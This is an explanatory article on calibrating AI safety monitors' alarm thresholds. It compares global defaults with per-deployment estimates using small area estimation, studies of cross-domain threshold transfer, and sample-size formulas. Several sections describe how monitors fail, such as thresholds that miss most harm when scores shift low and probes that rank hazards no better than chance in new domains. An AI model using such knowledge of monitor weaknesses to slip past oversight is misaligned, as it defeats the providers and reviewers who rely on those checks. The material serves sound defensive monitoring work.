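# How much local evidence should override a safety monitor's global calibration

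## Safety monitors, thresholds and small local samples

A safety monitor is a classifier or model that gives a suspicion score to each piece of an AI system's traffic, which may be a user's request, the system's answer, or an action that an AI agent takes with software tools. If the score exceeds a fixed threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and the provider can then block the answer, stop the session or pass it to a human reviewer. Providers run monitors against misuse such as computer crime and weapons development because training a model to refuse such requests is not reliable enough on its own.

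A provider normally sets the threshold once, using data pooled from many deployments. This pooled setting is the global default, and a deployment is one customer, product or domain in which the monitored system runs. A security firm's ordinary work looks much more like an attack than a bakery's does, so the same threshold may produce many false alarms at the security firm and hardly any at the bakery. The provider can respond with a local calibration, which is a threshold or score scale adjusted for one deployment using that deployment's data. Whether it should depends on how much it can learn from that data, and a new deployment usually has little.

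### From score to alarm

Monitors have two main designs. A text monitor is a second language model that reads the first model's inputs and outputs. An activation monitor, or probe, is a much smaller classifier that works on the first model's activations, the internal numbers that model already computes while processing text. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe with about 350,000 parameters for a large model called Beam. The probe produces a score between 0 and 1 at every token (a word or piece of a word) and flags the conversation at the first token whose score exceeds the threshold.

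A safety monitor raises an alarm on an input x when the input's score s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) use this rule for the probes they developed at Google DeepMind, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on its Gemini models. They also tested a version with two thresholds, in which inputs below the lower one pass, inputs above the upper one raise an alarm, and a language model judges those in between.

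Every scored case ends in one of four ways. The counts below are invented, for 100,000 sessions of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful.

| | Harmful session | Benign session |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 (caught) | 999 (false alarm) |
| No alarm | 10 (missed) | 98,901 (passed) |

Recall is the share of harmful sessions that raise an alarm, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign sessions that raise an alarm, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. Even at these rates, only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8%, come from harmful sessions, because benign sessions are far more common. A small change in the false-positive rate therefore greatly changes the reviewers' workload.

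One threshold governs both rates. Raising it, or loosening, gives fewer false alarms and more missed harm; lowering it, or tightening, does the reverse.

Both rates also depend on the alarm unit, meaning what counts as one case. Alfano and colleagues report that their probe detects 93.1% of harmful chunks, where a chunk is a stretch of conversation that holds one request, action or explanation. But they set the threshold to flag at most 5% of benign traces, and a trace is a whole conversation of many chunks. A monitor that flags 5% of benign traces will usually flag a much smaller share of benign chunks, so a false-positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing its unit.

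### Two meanings of calibration

In statistics, a score is calibrated when it matches a probability, so 80% of sessions that score 0.8 should be harmful. Engineers who work on monitors often use "calibration" to mean choosing the threshold so that a set share of benign cases raises an alarm.

The second procedure needs only benign cases. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) used 10,000 opening messages from WildChat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of them. With 10,000 messages, that threshold lies between the 100th and 101st highest scores. The 5% figure in Alfano and colleagues' work comes from the same kind of calibration.

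A monitor can be calibrated in one sense but not the other. Only the order of the scores matters for a false-positive rate, so an engineer could square every score and the threshold and get exactly the same alarms from different "probabilities". The probe for Beam shows why scores seldom match probabilities in live traffic. Alfano and colleagues gave harmful and benign chunks equal weight in training, as if half of all chunks were harmful. If a score of 0.99 were exactly right for that even mix, the odds of harm would be 99 to 1. In traffic where only 1 chunk in 1,000 is harmful, the same evidence gives odds of 99 to 999, a probability of about 9%.

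Local calibration can mean either kind of adjustment. The customer who complains of too many alarms is asking for a new threshold.

### A noisy local figure and a pooled figure that may be wrong

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* reports that thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a second public collection of chatbot conversations, depending on the monitor. Both collections hold general chat, so a deployment with an unusual kind of work could plausibly depart further from the default.

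So a pooled figure may be wrong for a particular deployment. The deployment's own figure has a different fault, which the following example illustrates with invented numbers.

- A provider has 40 deployments and uses the session as its alarm unit.
- At the default threshold, the true false-positive rate averages 1% across deployments, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points.
- Recall is 90% on a central test set.
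- 1 session in 1,000 is harmful.
- The provider draws 300 sessions of a new customer at random, and reviewers judge all 300 to be benign. Nine of them raised alarms. The customer wants fewer.

The direct estimate, from the customer's data alone, is 9 out of 300, or 3%. The pooled estimate, from the other deployments, is 1%. If the customer's true rate were 1%, a sample of 300 would contain nine or more alarms only about 4 times in 1,000, so the customer's rate is probably higher than average. How much higher is uncertain. If the true rate were 1.7%, one standard deviation above the average, about 7 samples in 100 would contain nine or more alarms, so that rate remains plausible. A true rate of 4% or 5% would also fit the sample.

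Suppose the provider treats the 3% as the true rate and resets the threshold so that 1% of the sample, three sessions, raises an alarm. The new threshold then lies between the third and fourth highest scores, so it depends on only a few sessions. If the true rate was 1.7%, the reset would probably push false alarms well below 1%, and the monitor would miss more harm than the target required. If the provider keeps the default and the true rate is 3%, the customer has three times the average number of false alarms for as long as the default stays in place.

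### How the US Census met the same problem

Statisticians have worked on this dilemma for decades under the name of small area estimation. A survey large enough for a state often reaches only a few people in each town, even when every town needs its own estimate. The "area" can be any subgroup with a small sample, not just a place. Molina (2024), in *Frontiers in Small Area Estimation Research*, traces the first use of a model for small area estimation to a 1945 survey of radio listening. Its statisticians had poor postal returns from 500 US counties and careful interviews from 85 of them. They worked out how the two were related in the 85 counties and used that relationship to make predictions for the other 415.

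The best-known case comes from the 1970s, when the US government shared out federal revenue among local communities partly according to their income per head. The income figures came from a 20% sample in the 1970 census, which was ample for a state but very small for a village. Rao and Molina, in *Small Area Estimation Methods, Applications and Practical Demonstration*, put the typical error at about 3 divided by the square root of the population, which is 30% for a place of 100 people and 10% for a place of 900. In its *Review of the Bureau of the Census Methodology* (1978), the federal auditor GAO called the reliability of the estimates for small communities questionable and warned that these communities might not be getting their proper share.

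The obvious alternative was to give each village its county's average. Molina quotes a 1973 definition of such "synthetic" estimates, which rely on the assumption that "the small areas have the same characteristics as the large area". Using a global default threshold similarly assumes that each deployment has the same characteristics as deployments overall.

In 1979, Robert Fay and Roger Herriot of the Census Bureau published a method for making estimates for places with fewer than 1,000 people. They took a weighted average of each place's own sample estimate and a prediction from county incomes, tax returns and house values, giving the prediction more weight when the place's own sample was less reliable. Statisticians call moving a direct estimate towards a pooled one "shrinkage", and say that the small area "borrows strength" from the others.

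The Bureau could check the results because in 1973 it had counted everyone in a random selection of these places. Rao and Molina report that in 17 places with fewer than 500 people, the direct estimates missed the true income by 28.6% on average, the county averages by 31.6% and the combined estimates by 22.0%. In seven places with between 500 and 999 people, the errors were 19.1%, 19.3% and 15.6%. Combining the estimates reduced the average error, but in 7 of the 17 smallest places the combined estimate was further from the truth than the direct one, and in one of them the error rose from 1.3% to 8.3%. A provider that shrinks its customers' estimates should likewise expect better figures overall and worse ones for some customers. The check was also flawed because the 1973 count, unlike the 1970 census, did not fill in missing incomes, so the combined estimates came out consistently too high.

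Molina notes that the Census Bureau still regularly uses the Fay–Herriot model, for instance to estimate local income and poverty. She adds that all such methods reduce noise but introduce some bias, which has to stay small, say under 10% of the true value, for the estimate to be useful.

Two versions of the method recur in the literature, both Bayesian. A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before the local data arrive, and then updates it with those data. For the provider in the example, the natural prior is the distribution of false-positive rates across its 40 deployments.

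In empirical Bayes, the analyst estimates the centre and width of that spread from all the deployments together, then treats both as known. Fay and Herriot did this. In hierarchical Bayes, the analyst treats the centre and width as uncertain and puts a prior on them. That uncertainty carries through to the final estimate and widens the range around it. Datta and Ghosh (2012), in *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation*, show that in a standard model the two methods give nearly the same estimates when there are many areas. The difference matters more with few areas, because the width is then poorly known.

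An early use of empirical Bayes on fire alarms is closer to safety monitoring than the income example is. In *Empirical Bayes Methods Applied to Spatial Analysis Problems*, Carter and Rolph (1973) estimated how likely an alarm from each street alarm box in the Bronx was to mean a building fire rather than a rubbish fire, some other emergency or a false alarm. They grouped the boxes into similar neighbourhoods, made the estimates from the alarms of 1967 to 1969, and tested a rule for sending out fire engines on the alarms of 1970.

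### What benign sessions can and cannot show

The fire department found out what had caused an alarm each time it sent an engine, and it had plenty of real fires to learn from. The provider in the example has 300 sessions, none of them harmful. It can use them to estimate the false-positive rate, which is the share of benign sessions that raise an alarm, but not recall, which is the share of harmful sessions that do.

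The mathematics makes the gap exact. Let h be the share of the customer's sessions that are harmful, f the false-positive rate and r the recall. Apart from a constant, and if the reviewers made no mistakes, the probability of the observed sample is

(1 − h)³⁰⁰ × f⁹ × (1 − f)²⁹¹.

The sample contains no harmful sessions, so it is equally probable whether the monitor catches 90% or 10% of this customer's harmful sessions. The recall r would affect the sample's probability only through a harmful session, which would contribute a factor of h × r if it raised an alarm and h × (1 − r) if it did not. The sample does provide a little information about h, the share of sessions that are harmful, because 300 benign sessions in a row would be unlikely if h were above 1%.

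If 1 session in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 300 contains no harmful sessions about 74% of the time, so the provider was not unlucky. It would have to review about 30,000 sessions to expect 30 harmful ones.

For this reason, developers measure the two rates on different kinds of data. Kramár and colleagues measured false positives on benign sets that included real user traffic with personal details removed. They measured missed harm on collections of attacks, including known jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards) and attacks that an automated system generated. Alfano and colleagues used an AI agent, playing the attacker, to generate much of their harmful material. Such collections make it possible to measure missed harm, but they cover only the attacks that somebody thought to include, and misuse at a particular customer may look different.

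The 90% recall in the example is therefore a pooled estimate, and shrinkage has no direct estimate to combine it with. The lack of a direct estimate also affects the customer's request. The scores of the nine false alarms show how far the threshold must rise to silence six of them, but the sample doesn't show how many harmful sessions would then pass without an alarm.

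## How far a threshold set in one domain holds in another

Most researchers who tested in 2026 whether a threshold set in one domain holds in another found false-positive rates well away from the target, usually above it and sometimes far below. They chose a threshold on one collection of benign cases, applied it unchanged to another, and counted the alarms. If a threshold that gives 1% false alarms in one deployment gave about 1% everywhere, the provider could attribute the customer's nine alarms to bad luck and keep the default.

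### Twenty regulatory domains

The largest set of comparisons comes from compliance monitoring, in which a detector judges whether a situation breaks a written rule. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) uses OmniCompliance, a dataset covering 20 domains, including European data protection law, US health privacy law, cryptocurrency regulation and the policies of companies such as Reddit and GitHub. Each case gives a rule and a scenario, and half of the cases are violations. The researchers deleted a field that stated the official outcome, such as a fine, because it revealed the answer.

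Their detector is a probe on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters. For each domain, they averaged the model's activations over compliant cases and over violations. A new case's score is its position along the direction given by the difference between the two averages. They then set a threshold for each domain and tested every domain's probe and threshold on each of the other 19, which makes 380 ordered pairs. The order matters because a threshold set on health may be too low for finance, while one set on finance may be too high for health.

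| | Same domain | Different domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking quality (AUROC) | 0.952 | 0.943 |
| False-positive rate of a threshold set for 5% | 5% | median 7%; 26–31% at the 95th percentile |
| False-positive rate of a threshold set to catch 95% of violations | 27.7% | mean 34.7%; 77–94% at the 95th percentile |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen compliant case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It hardly fell when the probe changed domain, and the lowest value among the 380 domain pairs was 0.79. The thresholds transferred much less well. The false-positive rate was a little above target in a typical pair, but at least five times the target in the worst 5% of pairs.

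Chance explains only part of this. Fifteen of the domains had 100 compliant test cases each, and about as many for setting the threshold. If the domains did not really differ, samples of that size would produce a rate above roughly 12% in only about 1 pair in 20. The smallest domain had 16 compliant test cases, so its figures are much noisier.

The benchmark probably makes the ranking look better than it is. A classifier that only counts words, and never sees the rule, reached an AUROC of 0.896. A direction that separates positive film reviews from negative ones reached 0.914. The probe clearly beat the best such baseline in 11 domains, one fewer than the standard the researchers had set in advance. Deleting the rule from the text left the probe's accuracy unchanged, so it seems to detect how violations sound in general. If violations sound much alike in all 20 domains, the ranking will transfer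 easily. Sadhu and colleagues found similar within-domain ranking on eleven other models with up to 72 billion parameters, but they ran the 380-pair threshold test only on the smallest.

### Why good ranking does not protect a threshold

AUROC measures how often violations score higher than compliant cases within one domain. If every score in that domain rises by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but more compliant cases exceed a fixed threshold. This could happen in a hospital, where harmless paperwork is full of patient records and a privacy monitor may give all of it slightly higher scores.

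Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and harmful scores follow the same curve centred on 2.35. The AUROC is then 0.952, and a threshold of 1.645 gives a false alarm rate of 5%. The table shows how that threshold performs if both curves shift by the same amount.

| Domain | Benign mean | Harmful mean | AUROC | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
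| Where the threshold was set | 0 | 2.35 | 0.952 | 5% | 76% |
| All scores higher by 1 | 1 | 3.35 | 0.952 | 26% | 96% |
| All scores lower by 1 | −1 | 1.35 | 0.952 | 0.4% | 38% |

Customers will soon complain if their scores run high. If their scores run low, the monitor misses 62% of harm instead of 24%, but they see almost no alarms and so have no reason to complain.

Sadhu and colleagues found a real case of the quieter failure when they tested ready-made guard models, which are language models trained to classify unsafe text. One of them, Qwen3Guard, ranked the compliance cases well, with an AUROC of about 0.9, but at its default threshold it caught only 8% of violations and flagged 0.2% of compliant cases. The researchers then used labelled cases from each domain to set a lower threshold. This change alone raised the model's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that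 are correct, from 0.16 to about 0.8.

The stricter the threshold, the more a shift in scores multiplies the false-positive rate. In the bell-curve example, raising all scores by one standard deviation turns 5% false alarms into 26%, about five times as many, and 1% into 9%, about nine times as many. A shift of less than half a standard deviation is enough to raise the rate from 1% to 3%, the rate in the new customer's sample, so the customer's work would not have to be very unusual to triple its false alarms.

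The other kind of calibration, in which a score should match a probability, also varies between domains. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets. They grouped each model's verdicts by confidence and measured the average gap between the confidence and the share of verdicts that were right. The gap averaged more than 10 percentage points for every model. For the first version of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, it ranged from 9 points on one set of prompts to 68 on another. Two years later, Sadhu and colleagues converted their own probe's scores into probabilities and found an average gap of 2.3 points within a domain and 15.6 across domains.

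### Curated prompts and real users

A developer without customers yet has to set the first threshold on whatever benign prompts are available. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a threshold holds on real users' prompts. They ran five detectors of jailbreak prompts with each of four open chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each of the 20 combinations, they set a 5% threshold on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied it to 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, which contain real users' messages.

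The researchers studied one detector, MTK, most closely. It compares a prompt's activations with those from 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half malicious. Its false-positive rate stayed near 5% on held-out Dolly prompts, but on ToxicChat it was 11.6% with Llama-3, 23.6% with Llama-2, 25.2% with Vicuna and 27.2% with Mistral. Of the 20 combinations of five detectors and four models, 19 had false-positive rates above 5% on ToxicChat, and 19 did on WildChat.

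Several checks support the result. A threshold set on 200 prompts is imprecise, but chance alone would rarely push the false-alarm rate above about 9%, and most combinations exceeded that. The researchers also set MTK's threshold on samples of ToxicChat as small as the Dolly sample and got fewer false alarms, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number. Removing WildChat messages with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed little, which suggests that mislabelled attacks did not cause the extra false alarms.

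MTK's design partly explains its poor results. Its benign reference prompts include 300 from Dolly, so it scores other Dolly prompts as especially safe and the threshold comes out too low. The supervised probe in the study has the same problem because it was trained on those prompts. But the other three detectors did not use Dolly as a reference, and they also exceeded the target in most cases.

When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on ToxicChat instead, its false-positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts was between 3.2% and 5.4%. Thresholds also transferred between ToxicChat and WildChat with less error than from Dolly to either. Real traffic from elsewhere seems a better starting point than curated prompts, but a threshold set on it can still be off by a factor of two or three, as the WildChat thresholds were on LMSYS-Chat-1M.

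Even a threshold that raises no false alarms during calibration can raise many when conditions change. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail that checks AI agents' replies by comparing texts for similarity. In calibration, the threshold gave no alarms on 192 legitimate replies from either of two models, Luna and Sol, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.6%. With new request templates and source formats, the guardrail flagged 7.8% of Luna's legitimate replies and 35.9% of Sol's. Raising the threshold to reach zero alarms in calibration had also cut its catches on Luna from 11 of 19 cases to 1, so an operator would have lost nearly all its detection and still had false alarms. Because the templates and formats changed together, the experiment can't show which caused the failure.

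### Long inputs and mixed sources

Deployments can differ in prompt length as well as subject matter. In Google DeepMind's tests for Gemini, Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds on short prompts, then tried the probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. They built the long prompts by surrounding ordinary coding requests, or requests for help with cyberattacks, with whole code repositories.

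| Probe | False alarms, short benign prompts | False alarms, long benign prompts | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averages over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention, weighted average over all tokens | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads, takes the highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention, takes the highest average over 10 tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

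All four probes look acceptable on short benign prompts. In long prompts, averaging token scores dilutes a harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens, which lowers the overall score. Using the highest token score can instead cause false alarms, because a long input gives harmless tokens many more chances to score high. Kramár and colleagues solved most of the problem by changing the probe's design. Training an attention probe on long inputs also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. A customer that pastes in entire codebases could therefore need a different threshold or probe from one in the same industry that asks short questions.

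The threshold for the Beam probe more closely resembles a provider's global default. Alfano and colleagues set it on conversations pooled from several sources, so that it flagged 5% of benign ones. On new conversations from the same mixture, it flagged 5.4% of benign ones, close to the target. But the rates for the separate sources, shown here with their standard errors, differed widely.

| Source | Benign conversations flagged, 5% setting | Harmful conversations caught, 5% setting | Harmful conversations caught, 1% setting |
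|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 2.5% ± 0.7 | 97.8% | 92.1% |
| Deployment data | 6.9% ± 0.6 | 92.5% | 72.7% |
| Handshake (data vendor) | 9.6% ± 2.3 | 98.1% | 93.2% |
| Gray Swan (data vendor) | 19.3% ± 8.6 | 89.8% | 77.0% |

The Gray Swan figure is very uncertain because the published rates and totals imply only 11 false alarms among 57 benign conversations. The gap between the synthetic and deployment data is much more certain. At the same threshold, the probe raised more false alarms and missed more harm on the deployment data. A shift of all scores in one direction could not cause both, so the scores of benign and harmful conversations must overlap more in that data. No threshold would therefore make the probe work as well there as it does on the synthetic data.

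Loosening the threshold from the 5% setting to the 1% setting reduced recall by 5.7 percentage points on synthetic conversations and by 19.8 points on deployment data. A provider that estimated this loss from synthetic conversations would have badly underestimated it for real traffic.

A threshold can also flag fewer benign sessions in a new domain than intended. Alfano and colleagues applied the same 5% setting to 3,217 benign sessions between programmers and coding agents, and the probe flagged only 0.56% of them. A deployment like that might have room for a threshold that flags more sessions.

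### When moving the threshold does not help

Local benign data can correct a threshold only if the monitor still ranks local harm above local benign work. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when that ranking fails. The study used models that answer questions about pictures, where the same request can be safe or dangerous depending on the picture. Asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food but not if the food is spoiled. The researchers trained probes at four depths in each of two models on one public benchmark and tested them on another, using VSCBench and MSSBench in both directions.

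Thresholds set to flag 5% of benign cases on VSCBench flagged between 1.7% and 13.6% of benign cases on MSSBench. Thresholds set the same way on MSSBench flagged between 55.0% and 79.5% on VSCBench. The researchers then reset each threshold using benign cases from the new benchmark, which brought every rate to between 4.2% and 5.1%. They measured those rates on the same cases they had used to set the thresholds, so results near 5% were almost guaranteed.

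With the corrected thresholds, however, the transferred probes caught on average only 6% to 14% of hazards, depending on the model and direction, compared with 34% to 89% for probes trained on the new benchmark. Even choosing the threshold with full knowledge of the answers raised recall to no more than 15%. The transferred probes had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.67, so some ranked hazards no better than guessing. A likely reason is that the labels in both benchmarks depend mostly on the picture, not the question, and a probe can learn what hazardous pictures look like in one benchmark without learning anything useful about the other.

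Sadhu and colleagues found the same limit when they tested outside their 20 regulatory domains. A probe trained only on compliance data had an average AUROC of 0.55 on seven datasets of toxic or unsafe text, and one trained only on those seven had an AUROC of 0.48 on compliance data. Their finding that ranking transfers well therefore applies to domains of a similar kind. A provider that has only benign local sessions can't check whether ranking has transferred to its own domain, because resetting the threshold brings the false-positive rate to its target either way.

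### A threshold with room to spare

Some thresholds transfer well. *CARE* (2026) describes a safety layer that checks AI-written medical summaries for omissions, with a risk limit of 15%. It reports 20 transfers of thresholds between datasets. The limit held in 19 of them, and the risk was 15.5% in the other. The thresholds held up because they had kept the risk well below 15% on the original data, and that margin absorbed most of the change.

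The authors call the transferred thresholds inefficient and still recommend recalibrating for each new domain, because the mathematical guarantee covers only data like the original. A safety monitor with a similar margin would have a global default set well inside the limit on missed harm. It would raise more false alarms in every deployment but exceed the limit less often in new ones.

### From benchmark domains to customers

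None of these studies reports false-positive rates for individual customers of a live system, and providers seldom publish them. Alfano and colleagues give a single rate for all their deployment data. Benchmark domains are a rough substitute for real customers, because each contains one kind of case in a uniform style. A customer may mix customer service, coding and document review, and the mixture can change from month to month. Scores can also change when the provider updates the underlying model.

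The 380 pairs also contain less information than their number suggests, because they come from only 20 domains. Each domain receives thresholds from the 19 others, so a single unusual domain could account for all 19 pairs in the worst 5%.

A global default should also do somewhat better than a threshold from one other domain, though it may still fit an unusual deployment poorly. If the scores in each domain shift independently, the difference between two domains is typically about 1.4 times (the square root of 2) the difference between one domain and the average. In the bell-curve example, using the average instead of the single domain would reduce the shift from 1 to about 0.7, and the false-positive rate from 26% to about 17%.

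A provider can learn more from its own records than from any of these benchmarks. It can calculate the share of sessions that raise an alarm in each deployment without reviewing any of them. Where harm is rare, that share is close to the false-positive rate. In the earlier table of 100,000 sessions, 1.09% raised an alarm and the false-positive rate was 1%. Comparing the shares across its 40 deployments would give the provider a rough idea of how much their false-positive rates differ. However, a deployment with many alarms may have a lot of real misuse, and only reviewers can tell whether it does.

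## How many local cases are needed

The number of a customer's sessions that reviewers should judge before the provider changes the threshold depends on what the provider wants to learn. About 300 benign sessions are enough to show that a very high threshold keeps false alarms under 1%. Measuring a 1% false-positive rate to within half its value takes about 1,600. Measuring recall requires harmful sessions, which a random sample rarely contains. These figures count independent cases, and a deployment often has far fewer independent cases than logged sessions.

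### What counts as one case

An AI agent may take ten steps in one session, and the monitor scores each of them. Suppose each step of a benign session has a 5% chance of raising an alarm, and the steps are independent. One step passes without an alarm with probability 0.95, so all ten pass with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The other 40% of benign sessions raise at least one alarm. In general, if each of n steps has a false-positive rate of p, the rate for the session is

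1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At 5% per step, this comes to 22.6% over five steps and 64.2% over twenty, according to Gao's (2026) audit of probes for AI agents, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*.

Steps in the same session are rarely independent, because an unusual subject may raise the score of every step. If all ten steps always raised alarms together, the session rate would stay at 5%, and if no two ever did, it would be 50%. The rate per step therefore only limits the session rate to between 5% and 50%. Collecting more steps does not narrow that range, so the provider has to count sessions instead.

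In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) choose their monitor's threshold by the share of safe output sequences it flags. The monitor flags a whole sequence as soon as one step crosses the threshold. A provider can calibrate the same way by keeping only the highest score from each session. If it instead set the threshold on single steps, and the steps were independent, it would need to flag about 0.5% of safe steps to flag 5% of safe ten-step sessions.

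Mixing units can make a result impossible to interpret. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's published test results for Claude 2, an early version of its model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Four out of 328 is a rate per prompt, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive responses, and readers can't calculate the rate per response because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were more harmful than a standard refusal.

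### Repeated sessions from one user

Sessions can also depend on one another. Someone who analyses malware every day will produce many high-scoring sessions, and after the first nine, the tenth adds little evidence about the customer's other users.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of sessions per user and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between users. Dividing the number of sessions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of independent sessions that would be equally informative. The table applies the formula to the 300 sessions in the example.

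| Source of the 300 sessions | ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 users, 1 session each | any | 1 | 300 |
| 30 users, 10 sessions each | 0.1 | 1.9 | 158 |
| 12 users, 25 sessions each | 0.1 | 3.4 | 88 |
| 30 users, 10 sessions each | 0.5 | 5.5 | 55 |
| 30 users, 10 sessions each | 1 | 10 | 30 |

In the last row, all of a user's sessions have the same outcome, so each user counts once. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the corrected margin of error as a "sliding scale" between this extreme and full independence.

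Ignoring the grouping makes an estimate look more certain than it is. Anglin (2026) simulated this in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, using a classifier that was right 90% of the time, a ρ of about 0.1 and roughly three texts per person. Nominal 95% intervals that treated the texts as independent contained the true value only about 92% of the time, and the shortfall was larger with 30 texts per person. Dividing by the design effect did not fully correct this when there were few people. With 20 people and 30 texts each, the corrected intervals contained the true value 93.0% of the time, and a further correction for the number of people raised this to 94.7%.

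Shared templates cause the same problem as shared users. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* drew its 192 legitimate test replies from only 24 request templates, so it calculated its margins of error by resampling whole templates. A provider that doesn't know ρ can avoid the problem of shared users by reviewing one session from each of many users, although heavy users then count for less than their share of the traffic.

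### Certifying a threshold

Suppose the provider wants to be 95% confident that a new threshold keeps the customer's false-positive rate at or below 1%. The safest threshold it can set from its sample is the highest benign score observed, so that only higher scores trigger an alarm.

This threshold is too low only if every session in the sample scored below the customer's top 1% of benign scores. Each session does so with probability 0.99, so n independent sessions all do so with probability 0.99ⁿ. The provider needs that probability to be 5% or less. For any target rate a and permitted chance of error d, the condition is (1 − a)ⁿ ≤ d, which gives

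n ≥ log d / log(1 − a).

*Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) uses this formula as the minimum sample for any classifier that produces a score, however the scores are distributed. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) works out the numbers for factory inspection, and they apply equally to safety monitors.

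| False-positive rate to certify | Minimum benign cases for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The new customer's 300 sessions therefore barely support a 1% threshold. If reviewers removed two as duplicates, or if a few came from the same user, the sample would be too small. Even the full sample supports that threshold only at the highest score. The table shows the chance that the true rate exceeds 1% when the provider picks a lower score.

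| Threshold | Sample sessions that still raise an alarm | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0 | 5% |
| Second highest | 1 | 20% |
| Third highest | 2 | 42% |
| Fourth highest | 3 | 65% |

If the provider resets the threshold so that three of the 300 sessions (1%) raise an alarm, the true rate is about as likely to be above 1% as below it. Similarly, when Tong and colleagues matched the observed rate to a 5% target in a simulation of 1,000 datasets, only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true rate below 5%.

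A provider may not need 95% confidence. Schirmer and colleagues compare it with a weaker guarantee, that the false-positive rate meets the target on average over many samples. This requires only 99 benign cases for a 1% target, or 19 for 5%. With 300 sessions, the provider could set the threshold at the third highest score, where the true rate averages 3/301, or just under 1%. However, the true rate would exceed 1% in about 42% of samples. In Schirmer and colleagues' tests on mathematical reasoning, the monitor with the stronger guarantee caught fewer wrong answers.

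The guarantee also depends on the formula. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses a general inequality that holds for every threshold at once and adds √(ln(2/d) / 2n) to the target rate. For 300 sessions (n = 300) and 95% confidence (d = 0.05), this adds 7.8 percentage points, so a threshold set at 1% would guarantee only 8.8%. The exact calculation guarantees 1% from the same data because it covers a single threshold.

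Certification makes the monitor miss more harm. Setting the threshold at the highest of n benign scores gives an average true false-positive rate of 1/(n + 1), a standard result that Berlin (2026) explains in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*. For 300 sessions, that is 0.33%, a third of what the provider was willing to accept. In the earlier bell-curve example, where harmful scores centre on 2.35, lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.33% reduces the share of harm caught from 51% to 36%.

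Setting the new customer's threshold at the highest score would silence all nine false alarms. But as *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* states, controlling false positives does not limit the share of harmful cases the monitor misses.

### Measuring a rate

A certificate sets an upper limit on the false-positive rate but doesn't show what the rate is. The provider has to measure the rate to decide whether the customer has three times the average number of false alarms.

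In a sample of n independent cases, an observed rate p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. If the provider wants that margin to be a fraction r of the rate itself, it needs 2√(p(1 − p)/n) = rp. For small p, the factor 1 − p is close to 1, which leaves

n ≈ 4/(r²p).

Berlin, who works on security classifiers at Cisco, uses this rule to plan calibration samples.

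| True false-positive rate | Cases to measure it within 50% | Within 25% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 160 | 640 | 4,000 |
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |

"Within 50%" of a 1% rate means between 0.5% and 1.5%. The precision depends on the number of false alarms, np, which must be about 4/r² for a relative margin of r. The provider needs about 16 false alarms for a margin of 50%, 64 for 25% and 400 for 10%, however rare they are.

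The new customer's sample has nine false alarms, so the margin of error is about two-thirds of the measured rate. An exact calculation gives a 95% interval from about 1.4% to 5.6%, so a customer who appears to have three times as many false alarms as average could have anywhere from slightly more than average to over five times as many. If the true rate is 3%, the provider would need about 530 sessions to measure it to within half its value and 2,100 to measure it to within a quarter.

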